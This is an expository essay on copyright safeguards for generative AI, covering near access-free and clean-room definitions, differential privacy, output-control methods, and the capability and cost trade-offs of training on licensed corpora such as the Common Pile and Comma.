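The safe model can copy C only by coincidence or because the prompt supplies it. For a page of a novel, the chance of a coincidence might be 1 in 10⁹⁰. With k = 10, the real model's chance of producing that page is at most 1,024 times larger, or about 1 in 10⁸⁷. The bound is much less useful for a simple cartoon figure. If the safe model draws the figure in 35% of its pictures when a user describes it, any k above about 1.5 allows the real model to draw it every time.

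Training a separate safe model for each of millions of works would cost far too much. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data in two and train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If every protected work is in only one half, one of the two models is safe for it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, divided by a number Z(x) that makes them add up to 1:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

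Suppose q₁ recites one poem half the time, q₂ recites a different poem half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. Each model would almost never produce the other's poem, so the combined model recites neither, and k is 1 bit. The method fails if the same poem is in both halves of the training data, so a developer has to find duplicates and quotations before splitting it.

Vyas and colleagues also suggest using a safe model trained on a small dataset that people have checked carefully and that contains only uncopyrighted or properly licensed material. A model trained on much more data could be compared with one trained only on a licensed corpus. The licensed-only model trivially meets the definition, with k equal to 0, for any work that left no trace in the corpus, because it is its own safe model.

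The definition does not cover trademarks. It does not cover style either, because C is a single work and not everything an artist has made.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses a single prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose the training program builds a hidden table that lists each work under a description of its ideas. When a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work, and otherwise it behaves normally. Cohen's example is a prompt that lists the themes of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

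We can train a model of this kind on each half of the data and combine the two. The model whose half includes the book gives it a probability of 1 and every other output 0. The other model gives the book some tiny probability, say 10⁻⁹⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁹⁰ for the book and 0 for every other output. After rescaling, the book has a probability of 1, so the combined model outputs it every time.

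This does not contradict the theorem, because the splitting method lets k vary with the prompt. Here k is about 299 bits, which is too high to be a real limit, but a user who typed in a few themes could not know that.

Cohen's other proof keeps k fixed and small but allows many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. With k = 0.1, the real model can answer a question about one bit of its training data correctly 53.6% of the time and still stay within the limit. Because the limit applies to each prompt separately, a user can ask about each bit 5,500 times, take the majority answer, and recover a 12,000-bit page without an error at least 99% of the time.

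Nobody would build either model by accident, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice. But Cohen also describes an experiment that gives some reason for concern, in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by a variant of Vyas and colleagues' methods. Given a target picture's original caption, the generator copied the picture in 0.40% of attempts. Repeating the prompt and keeping the closest result raised the success rate to 13.64%. Specially optimized prompts raised these rates to 8.52% and 77.36% respectively. The theorem does not strictly apply to the variant they tested, so these results are evidence against the method but not the definition.

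### The legal objections

The objection Cohen calls the sharpest comes from *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023): a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees. If an output matches a training item, the defendant had access to that item through the model, and a comparison with another model does not change that. In Cohen's view, near access-freeness helps only by making similar outputs rare. A developer with a truly clean licensed corpus does not face this objection.

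*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that tests of how much a work influenced a model are too strict, because copyright law permits a great deal of influence. Anyone may reuse a book's facts and ideas, and a parody may borrow heavily from its target, as the rap group 2 Live Crew did from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". A near access-free model could produce that parody only about as often as a model that had never trained on the song.

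Training the song's own safe model on the song would not solve this, because the real model also has to stay close to the safe models for all other works. If any of those makes no use of the song, the parody stays improbable.

They also consider the tests too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who had authorized only one. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still reproduce what Goldsmith's copyright protects, even if the portraits were fair use. A developer who licensed the portraits from their owner would have the same problem.

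Cohen replies that the aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, not to replace copyright law with a formula. Making a condition too strict is therefore a less serious error than making it too lenient, because a strict condition still protects rights holders even if it blocks some lawful outputs. This answers the complaint about strictness well, but it makes the Warhol example more pressing, which Cohen's definition is designed to deal with.

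### The clean-room definition

Cohen starts with a graph of works, in which an arrow runs from each work to every later work that stems from it in a way that matters for copyright. Goldsmith's photograph, for example, has arrows to Warhol's portraits. Every work also counts as stemming from itself, so scrubbing a dataset D of a work c means deleting c and everything else that stems from it. If c is the photograph, the portraits are deleted too.

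The definition covers the user as well as the model. A user may know anything, including protected works, and may send any number of prompts before settling on a final work. Let R(c) be the probability that this final work is substantially similar to c. Let R₀(c) be the same probability in the clean room, a hypothetical setting where the same user, behaving in the same way, works with a model trained on the scrubbed dataset.

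A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work c, the user's chance of copying c in the clean room for c is at most β, whatever the user knows. The chance of copying any of the protected works from which nothing in the dataset stems must also be at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying a protected work with the real model.

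This definition rules out the hidden table, because a user who types in only the themes of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* would almost never get the book's text in the clean room. A method that outputs the whole book in response to that prompt therefore fails the test. Sending many prompts does not get around the definition either, because it applies to what the user produces at the end.

Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but nobody has measured it, and users cannot check their own. The approach assumes that people can avoid being unduly influenced by works they know. Cohen writes "I don't have a good answer" for why they should be able to, and appeals to the fact that people manage it every day.

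### What follows for a licensed corpus

Suppose that nothing in a corpus D stems from a particular novel c. Scrubbing then deletes nothing, and the real model is already the clean-room model:

scrub(D, c) = D, so R(c) = R₀(c) ≤ β

A careful user's risk of copying the novel is therefore just the clean-room risk, and the developer needs no filter or second model to achieve this. The risk does not grow with the number of absent works, because a single β covers them all. The result holds automatically for anything written after the developer finished collecting data, since no document in that data can stem from a later work.

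This is the strongest guarantee that exclusion offers, and it is almost true by definition. It shows that the two risks are equal, not that either is small. The clean-room risk is negligible for a page of prose but may be high for a simple design.

The definition therefore does not protect users who steer the model towards a work. Someone who describes a Minion without naming it may well get one from a model that was never trained on Minions, so that user is not β-blameless for any small β. Intent makes no difference, so a designer who had never heard of the Minions and happened to type the same prompt would run the same risk. The definition also assumes that users only send prompts and receive outputs, so it does not cover someone who downloads the model and trains an adapter on a painter's work.

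The guarantee also depends on the premise that nothing in the corpus stems from the work. If a single holiday photograph in the corpus shows a Snoopy mug, that photograph stems from Snoopy, so scrubbing deletes it. The clean-room model is then no longer the same as the real model, and the equation no longer holds for Snoopy. The real model might still never draw him, but the developer can't prove that with this argument. The result still holds for works that really are absent from the corpus.

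Even a licensed derivative, such as a photograph of a character, can lead a model to copy the original without permission. For this reason, Cohen rejects Vyas and colleagues' suggestion that a properly licensed dataset yields a safe model. CommonCanvas, for example, drew Mickey Mouse after training on licensed photographs of him. The work also has to be kept out of the training data for every part of the system. If an image generator uses a text encoder trained on web pictures of Snoopy, removing such pictures from the generator's own data alone does not create a clean room.

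### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can partly close the second gap. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing any one item makes no set of possible results much more likely:

P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′) + δ

Here D and D′ differ by one item. A smaller ε means each item has less influence. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training.

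Cohen shows that this protects blameless users if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it stems from any given protected work. A golden dataset may contain the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright.

The proof is short. Let N be the number of protected works from which something in the dataset stems. The works outside the dataset add at most β to the user's risk, as before. For each work inside it, scrubbing removes only one item, so differential privacy limits the risk to e^ε × β + δ. Adding these up gives

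κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

When δ is negligible, this is roughly e^ε × β × N. The table shows the resulting limits on a user's risk for example values, with δ set to 0.

| ε | Protected works in the data (N) | Limit if β = 10⁻⁶ | Limit if β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | None (above 100%) | 3% |
| 5 | 20,000 | None (above 100%) | 0.3% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 5.4% | 0.005% |
| Any | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |

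The last row covers a corpus with no protected works. The difference between this row and the others is the value of excluding works entirely instead of limiting their influence.

Cohen illustrates the theorem with Stephen King, who might accept a risk of 10⁻⁹ when writing a bestseller, and a man writing a wedding toast, who might accept 10⁻¹. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, e^ε is about 148 and e^ε × N is about 30 million, so King would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the man writing the toast about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The paper gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, apparently because its rounded figures leave out the factor e^ε. The correction changes little for King, since Cohen already suggests that he might do better to avoid the model, but it means that the man writing the toast would have to be nearly as careful as Cohen thinks anyone can be.

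These limits are pessimistic because the proof adds up the risks from all N works, however different they are. For example, a user who wants a realistic picture of a bird will not get the Cat in the Hat. Cohen expects that counting only the works that share the user's ideas would greatly reduce N.

For a licensed corpus, the relevant N is the number of unlicensed works embedded in it, provided that each appears only once. A little-known painter's mural in the background of one wedding photo might meet that condition, and differential privacy would then protect a work that no developer would think to put on a list. Snoopy would not meet it, because he appears in many pictures. If a character appears in two pictures, the argument has to be applied twice, and the factor e⁵ becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With ten pictures it becomes e⁵⁰, which makes the limit useless.

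Cohen thinks someone could assemble a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items at considerable expense, but calls the approach hopeless for a base model. It is more realistic for fine-tuning. A developer could also use the idea to decide who pays when copying occurs. Cohen proposes that the provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could establish by examining the data. With a licensed corpus, the rule could simply be that the provider pays if any unlicensed trace of the work turns up.

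### Controlling outputs instead

A developer can also train on everything and try to control what comes out. One such method, by He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, uses a licensed model as the yardstick that Vyas and colleagues had in mind. It runs a web-trained model r alongside a model s trained only on the Common Pile, and chooses each token from a blend of the two:

p(token) ∝ s(token)ʷ × r(token)¹⁻ʷ

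The program sets the weight w, which is between 0 and 1, as low as it can while keeping the blend within a fixed distance of the licensed model. When the web-trained model starts to reproduce a novel, it gives very high probability to words that are unlikely under the licensed model, and the program shifts the blend towards the licensed model. Any distance left unused on easy tokens carries over to later ones, and the program allows less distance from the start if the prompt looks memorized.

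The researchers tested this on excerpts from 16 novels still in copyright, pairing Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a small licensed model of their own. At a setting that reduced copying from Llama's level by at least 75% of the gap between the two models, 53% of the factual claims in the blend's biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the licensed model alone. The blend scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, and the licensed model scored 3.0. Generation was only about 1.1 times slower.

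The measured drop in copying is more convincing than the formal guarantee, which depends on how much distance from the licensed model the developer allows. If the licensed model gives each correct token of a 200-token passage a probability of one half, its chance of producing the whole passage is 1 in 2²⁰⁰. But an allowance of one bit per token adds up to 200 bits, so the guarantee would permit a model that always produces the passage. The main version of the method also limits only the average distance, which is weaker than the limit that near access-freeness places on every output.

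Simpler controls did worse in the same tests. Instructing the model not to output copyrighted text barely reduced copying, and copying rose slightly with one model. A filter that blocked short runs of words from a list of protected texts reached the 75% mark for only one of six pairs of models.

Image filters have the same drawback as software for finding embedded works. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks Spider-Man has probably trained on pictures of him. The system as a whole may therefore still rely on those pictures, even if the developer removes every trace of Spider-Man from the generator. This is less of a concern for copying, because a filter that only rejects pictures cannot add anything to them. But a developer who wants to use no unlicensed work at all would have to license the filter's training pictures too.

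Filters also miss some infringing pictures and block some lawful ones. Software that catches one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss another, since no program can decide in every case whether two works are substantially similar. A stricter filter will block parodies and unrelated superheroes in red and blue. Whether a picture is fair use may also depend on what the user does with it after the filter has run.

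Alkhatib and colleagues, in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, propose judging a system by statistical limits on its outputs. The developer chooses a grader, which may be a person or a program, and a threshold for an acceptable output. The system must then meet two targets. For example, at least 95% of ordinary requests must get an acceptable picture, and at least 99% of requests meant to produce Snoopy must fail to do so. Excluding works from the training data is one way to meet these targets, but the developer may use any other, including refusals, filters and further training. Anyone with suitable test requests can check the result.

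Such limits are easier to understand than a value of k, and they cover users who describe a character, as long as the test includes such requests. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in a million is bad, a developer would need about three million test outputs with no failures. The test requests also have to resemble what users will actually type, and people trying to get Snoopy will change their prompts. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and point to statistical methods that tolerate some change. Above all, somebody has to name the protected work and grade the outputs, so the test gives no assurance to an artist nobody thought to include.

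Output control can also help pay owners. In *©Plug-in Authorization for Human Copyright Protection in Text-to-Image Model*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train an adapter to capture a style such as Picasso's, subtract the adapter from the model's weights, and then train the model further to repair the damage to ordinary pictures. Adding the adapter back restores the style, so a service could charge users for it and pass money to the owner. An artist could then control later use of the style, but the base model would already have trained on the work.

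The same is true of any control applied after training. Alkhatib and colleagues ask whether people should prefer a model that never trained on their data but may reveal private facts about them, or one that trained on their data but is guaranteed not to reveal those facts. They choose the guarantee, but concede that data-protection law mostly regulates how companies use data, not what their models output. Bogen and colleagues note, in discussing privacy, that suppressing outputs may not remedy the complaint of someone who never consented to the use of their data. An illustrator who refused to let a company train on their drawings has the same complaint.

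## What a restricted corpus costs in capability

A developer who respects an illustrator's refusal has to train without the drawings, and the model misses whatever it would have learned from them. Restricting the whole corpus this way leaves the developer with less material than a rival who copies the open web, and the developer usually has to repeat some of it during training. The mix of material also changes, with more patents and court opinions and fewer recipes and match reports. The developer also has to pay rights holders for licenses or pay staff to find works that are free to use.

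These losses in capability are easy to confuse with each other and with the effect of a small budget, because teams that build public licensed corpora rarely have as much computing power as a large AI company.

### The same model on seven corpora

Kandpal and colleagues isolated the effect of content by training identical models, each with 1.7 billion weights, on seven different corpora. Each model trained on 28 billion tokens, a small part of any one corpus, so a shortage of text hardly mattered. The researchers gave the models seven multiple-choice tests, five of which are in the table. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and ARC covers school science. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene. PIQA covers practical physical problems, and CommonSenseQA covers everyday knowledge.

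| Training data | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonSenseQA | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 26.3 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.6 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 39.6 |
| Common Pile | 29.5 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 40.8 |
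| OSCAR | 27.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 38.0 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 43.7 |

Models trained on the Common Pile scored higher on every test than models trained on the other licensed corpora, though Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests are in English and much of its text is not. The Common Pile models also did better overall than those trained on the Pile, which contains a great deal of unlicensed text, and about as well as those trained on OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus. Only models trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, did clearly better.

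On MMLU the Common Pile model scored 0.4 points higher than the FineWeb model, and on ARC the two tied. The MMLU lead means little, especially as guessing would score 25%. The Common Pile model's deficits on tests of everyday common sense were much larger, at 8.3 points on HellaSwag, 7.6 on PIQA and 4.0 on CommonSenseQA.

Kandpal and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to the Common Pile's shortage of text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which is common on the web. They cite research showing that scores on this test depend most on such text. Scientists often publish under open licences because their funders require it, but people who blog about their hobbies have no such requirement.

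The seven tests may be slightly unfair to the Common Pile, since none involves programming and a good part of its training mixture is code. But the mixture also includes some question-and-answer datasets, which might have helped. Training without them lowered the average from 40.8 to 40.0 and the HellaSwag score from 39.9 to 37.6.

### Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text

Min and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Open License Corpus. They trained three models with 1.3 billion weights each, the first on public-domain text alone, the second on that text plus material under permissive software licences, and the third on all of this plus works requiring attribution. They compared these with Pythia, a model of about the same size trained on the Pile.

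The measure was perplexity, e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Test text | Public domain | Adding software licences | Adding attribution licences | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 15.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
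| Code | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |
| Average of 14 kinds | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The public-domain model predicted legal documents better than Pythia did, as one would expect, since legal text made up 86% of its training data. But it predicted product reviews very poorly. Adding code to the training data reduced perplexity on code from 13.5 to 2.7, and adding Wikipedia produced the largest improvement on Wikipedia text. Across types of text, the model fell further behind Pythia when the wording of the test text overlapped less with the corpus (a correlation of −0.72).

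The public-domain model also trained on only 60 billion tokens in total, while the other two trained on 250 billion and 350 billion, so less training explains some of its deficit. But it can't explain why the model did so well on law and so badly on reviews. A licensed model can evidently match a web-trained one on the kinds of text it has trained on, but it does worse on other kinds.

### Comma against web-trained models

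In 2025 Kandpal and colleagues trained the two full-size versions of Comma, each with seven billion weights, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. They compared them with web-trained models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first two Llama models from 2023. They also included Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which had trained on 36 trillion tokens, to show what much more training could achieve.

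The table gives their scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, a programming test on which a model gets credit for a problem if any of ten attempts works. The last column is an average recalculated without HumanEval and the other programming test.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests | Average without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
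| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma beat Llama 1 and Llama 2 by one or two points on average when compared at the same training budget. This was an achievement, because many people had doubted that openly licensed text could produce a competitive model. But the lead comes entirely from two programming tests, and without them Comma is about one point behind Llama 1 and one and a half behind Llama 2. DeepSeek LLM, another web-trained model with a budget of two trillion tokens, averaged 58.8 across all 11 tests, slightly ahead of Comma.

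Comma's HellaSwag score again shows the effect of missing content. Qwen3 trained on 36 times as many tokens as Llama 1 but scored less than one point higher on this test, so more data of the usual kind seems to help little. After two trillion tokens, Comma is still about 12 points behind both Llama models, and it probably needs more everyday writing rather than just more text.

Comma does well on MMLU and HumanEval for a model of its budget, but Qwen3 scores 27 points higher on MMLU and 50 points higher on HumanEval. Some of that gap must come from two years of better training methods, and some from the amount of training data. Training Comma on as many tokens as Qwen3 would require repeating Comma's 464-billion-token corpus about 78 times.

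### What repeated text is worth

Kandpal and colleagues describe the Common Pile as an eight-terabyte corpus, but filtering reduced it from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. Most of the loss was code, which shrank from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26. Patents, whose wording is peculiar and repetitive, made up more than a third of what remained. The developers used only a quarter of the patent text in the one-trillion-token run.

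The team made up the difference by repeating better sources, such as research papers, Wikipedia, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. About 74% of the tokens in the main stage of that run came from six passes through sources that together contain only about 120 billion tokens of distinct text. For the two-trillion-token version, the team ran the same mixture twice, so the model went through the research papers about 12 times and some small collections of textbooks and news 16 times.

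A developer can make the content of a licensed corpus less unusual by giving patents less weight, but this worsens the shortage of text because the remaining documents must then supply more of the training data.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested how useful repeated text is by training more than 400 language models, with up to nine billion weights, while varying the amount of distinct text and the number of passes through it. A model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion distinct tokens.

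They fitted a formula to the results. Let U be the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The training is then worth as much as a single pass over D′ fresh tokens, where

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* is a constant that determines how fast repeats lose their value, and the experiments put it at about 15. For 16 passes, R is 15 and

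D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 10.5U

Sixteen passes over a corpus are therefore worth about as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much fresh text. The average repeat has 63% of the value of new text, and the sixteenth pass has only about 38%. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the corpus, so a little repetition loses almost no value. However often a developer repeats the data, the formula never gives more than 16 times the unique text (16U). For Comma's 464 billion tokens, that limit is about 7.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of what Qwen3 trained on.

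More recent work suggests that this is optimistic. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each model trained on repeated text directly with models trained on fresh text. They looked for the number of passes at which the average repeat is worth half as much as new text, and found that it depends on the number of training tokens, D, per weight in the model, N:

passes at half value ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

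The two-trillion-token Comma had about 286 training tokens per weight, which gives 10 or 11 passes. Under the older formula, the average repeat would still be worth about 74% as much as new text at that point. Chai and Xiong also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The older formula cannot describe such runs, because in it a repeat never has negative value.

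Chai and Xiong also found that, for the same total amount of repetition, loss was higher when the repeats fell on a small part of the data, which is roughly what Comma's developers did. The developers may still have been right to do so, since the alternative was more patents, and Chai and Xiong did not test that trade-off. Chai and Xiong also found that a fixed supply of text limits the useful size of a model. With a billion distinct tokens, they predicted the lowest loss at about 300 million weights and between five and six passes, and using more compute beyond that made the model worse.

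The formula for half value was fitted to models with at most 361 million weights, so applying it to Comma is a large extrapolation. Both formulas also assume that every part of the corpus is repeated equally often. But under both, the first few repeats are nearly as useful as new data, and no amount of repetition makes half a trillion tokens as useful as 36 trillion.

### Pictures

Image generators seem to need less data. Gokaslan and colleagues trained CommonCanvas on at most 67 million Creative Commons pictures, less than 3% the size of the LAION collection behind Stable Diffusion 2. When people compared pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, they preferred the small CommonCanvas model's picture to Stable Diffusion 2's 37% of the time if the CommonCanvas model had trained only on pictures licensed for commercial use, and 38% of the time if its training set also included non-commercial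 ones. With a larger network, the difference from Stable Diffusion 2 was no longer statistically significant.

People often cite this result as evidence that openly licensed pictures are enough, but it only partly supports that claim. The licensed model matched Stable Diffusion 2 only with a larger network, which had 2.6 billion weights, three times as many. When the networks were the same size, people clearly preferred the web-trained model. The larger network was also trained on pictures licensed only for non-commercial use, which a company selling a service could not safely use. The study did not run the same test on the larger network trained only on commercially licensed pictures.

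The same team found that 10 million web pictures trained a generator about as well as 1.1 billion, which also suggests that huge collections are unnecessary. Quality, which they measured by comparing the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, dropped only at one million. The researchers suspect that the network was too small to benefit from more data. If so, the finding may not hold for today's much larger generators.

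An average score over ordinary scenes can also hide weaknesses in rarer subjects. Besides its trouble with faces, CommonCanvas did worse than the web-trained model on paintings and general photography. The captions may explain some of this, because CommonCanvas trained on machine-written captions and the tests it did badly on used captions from the web. Its training photographs are also too old to show what recent phones or cars look like.

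Developers who want to avoid Creative Commons conditions now have a reasonably large collection too. In November 2024 the company Spawning released 12.4 million captioned pictures, all in the public domain or under CC0, according to Open Future's *PD12M* (2024). They came from Wikimedia Commons, museums and other cultural institutions, and the nature website iNaturalist. By Gokaslan and colleagues' measure, this is just enough to train an image generator of 2022 quality, though given these sources it might be better at plants and paintings than at everyday scenes such as kitchens.

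People pay for Adobe's Firefly, Bria's generators and Moonvalley's video model Marey, which is some evidence that licensed data can support useful tools. But sales are a poor measure of how these products compare with the best web-trained generators. Independent tests of the difference are hard to find, and these companies also differ from their rivals in budget, network design and the amount of data they could license.

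### Old, official and technical writing

A public-domain corpus is skewed toward old books and government documents because of the rules that put works in the public domain. The German Commons, which also includes openly licensed text, is a clear example. According to Gienapp and colleagues, news makes up 47% of its tokens and cultural works, mostly books, another 35%. Most of the news comes from digitized archives, including German newspapers printed between 1671 and 1994. Scientific writing accounts for 0.5% and economic writing for less than 0.1%.

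Gienapp and colleagues warn that this gives the corpus a nostalgia bias and say that adding contemporary German is the most important next step. They also expect the corpus to overrepresent formal writing from institutions and to contain little Swiss, Austrian or Low German. Public-domain data can also be unrepresentative of some demographic groups, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* points out, because books from 1900 contain little writing by people who could not easily publish at the time.

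Gienapp and colleagues found very little abuse in old newspapers. They ran a toxicity classifier on about 385,000 paragraphs, grading each from 0 to 7 for violence and for hostility about ability, sex, origin or religion. None scored above 3 in any category, and 95% scored 0 when averaged across categories. Violence was the most common problem, with about 14% of paragraphs scoring above 0.

This is reassuring about slurs and threats but not about opinions. An editorial from 1890 can explain in polite German why women should not vote, and a classifier that looks for hostility may well give it a 0. The test also covers only the corpus, not a model trained on it. Finding out how much of the period's outlook such a model absorbs would require training one and asking it about women, foreigners or medicine.

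Scanning also introduces errors, because software misreads old typefaces and damaged pages. It is especially likely to misread German letters such as ä and ß. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training examples affect a model, used Common Corpus but first dropped every document in which fewer than 85% of the characters were letters or digits, partly to remove such errors.

Comma's training data is skewed differently, because its developers gave old books little weight. Books published before 1929 and those from Project Gutenberg supplied less than 2% of the tokens in the main stage of training, while one collection of research papers supplied 27%. Its writing should therefore be more technical than old-fashioned. This hardly matters for a programming assistant, but it would be a drawback in a chatbot for teenagers.

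### Licensed language models in late 2026

Most public licensed models released since 2025 have been smaller or more specialized. The main new English model is TinyComma, which He and colleagues released in February 2026. They trained its 1.8 billion weights on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile, ending with a stage that was 70% Wikipedia and its sister sites. It did better on standard tests than other openly licensed models of its size but worse than the seven-billion-weight Comma models. He and colleagues built it mainly as a safe reference model for their copying filter, rather than to compete with current chatbots.

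The DFM Decoder extends Comma to Danish. Common Corpus also remains in use, but *Under the Influence* trained only small models on it, using the GPT-2 design from 2019. The German Commons paper presents a corpus without a model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026), which advises researchers on which models to use, still names Comma and Common Corpus as the licensed options.

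Comma, the best-documented licensed language model, scores on average about as well as web-trained models of its size from 2023. As of December 2026, that is a gap of more than three years. Qwen3 8B, which was already far ahead of Comma, is itself old and small. Current leading models work for hours as agents on programming and research tasks. Comma is a base model without the further training this requires, and nobody appears to have tested a licensed-only model on such tasks.

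The licences explain only part of this gap. In the controlled test, where every model had the same design and budget, choosing the Common Pile over FineWeb lowered scores by 2.9 points on average. The two-trillion-token Comma is 13.9 points behind Qwen3. The two comparisons use different tests, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that the budget, the amount of data and the training methods matter more than the kind of text. A company with a large budget and many paid licences could probably get much closer than a university project did. It would still be limited by how often data can usefully be repeated, unless it found several trillion more tokens.

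### Finding more text

Some of the shortage will ease as more openly licensed work appears. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile's data dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is growing quickly. But much of that recent data is code, most of which they filtered out before training.

Training on code can also help a model with ordinary language. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested the models only on language tasks. This suits licensed corpora because programmers have long shared code under open licences. A developer could also change the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion language models make better use of repeated text than the usual models, which predict one token at a time.

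Synthetic text is a more obvious way to stretch a corpus, and producing it can take little computing. Captioning the pictures for CommonCanvas took only about 1,120 hours on a single graphics processor. A developer could have Comma rewrite the corpus it was trained on, to avoid bringing in what a web-trained model learned from unlicensed works. The varied wording might make repetition less wasteful, but rewriting could not supply facts or experiences that the corpus never contained. For example, if the corpus has hardly any blog posts about marathon training, Comma cannot write many convincing ones.

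### Paying for it

The only other way to get that text is to buy it. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that this would cost billions of dollars, but the total depends heavily on what the money is for. The writers who imitated famous novelists for Chakrabarty's experiment would have charged about $25,000 for 100,000 words. At that rate, a trillion tokens of new writing, or about 740 billion words, would cost about $185 billion, so no developer will commission a training corpus.

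Licensing existing work is far cheaper than commissioning new work, because the author has already written it and can sell it elsewhere too. If a developer paid $100 for a 100,000-word novel and the same rate per word for all other text, a trillion tokens would cost about $740 million. At $1,000 a novel, they would cost $7.4 billion. A corpus as large as Qwen3's would cost about $27 billion even at the lower price. The largest AI companies could afford some of these sums but a university could not, so a rule that required payment for everything might leave the field to those companies.

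These figures also leave out the work of finding the owners. News and modern books, where Min and colleagues' models fell far behind, mostly belong to publishers that can license thousands of works in one contract. The blogs and hobby pages that would help with HellaSwag belong to millions of people, and finding the owner of a cycling blog last updated in 2011 could cost much more than the licence. Using openly licensed text avoids the fees, but curating it still takes labour. Kandpal and colleagues spent two years curating the Common Pile, with help from more than a dozen institutions.

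### Keeping unlicensed works in a separate store

Min and colleagues proposed a compromise called SILO. The developer trains the model only on low-risk text and puts everything else in a datastore, a searchable collection that the model retrieves text from while running. Nothing in the datastore affects the model's weights, so the developer can remove a book at any time by deleting its entries.

In the version that worked best, the datastore has an entry for every token in the added text. Each entry pairs the token with a list of numbers that represents the words before it. When the model has to predict the next token, the system finds the stored passages whose preceding words are most like the current ones and checks which tokens followed them. It then mixes the two predictions:

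p(token) = λ × p(token | model) + (1 − λ) × p(token | datastore)

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If "interest" usually follows "the central bank raised" in the stored news articles, that word becomes more likely, even if the model was trained on little financial news.

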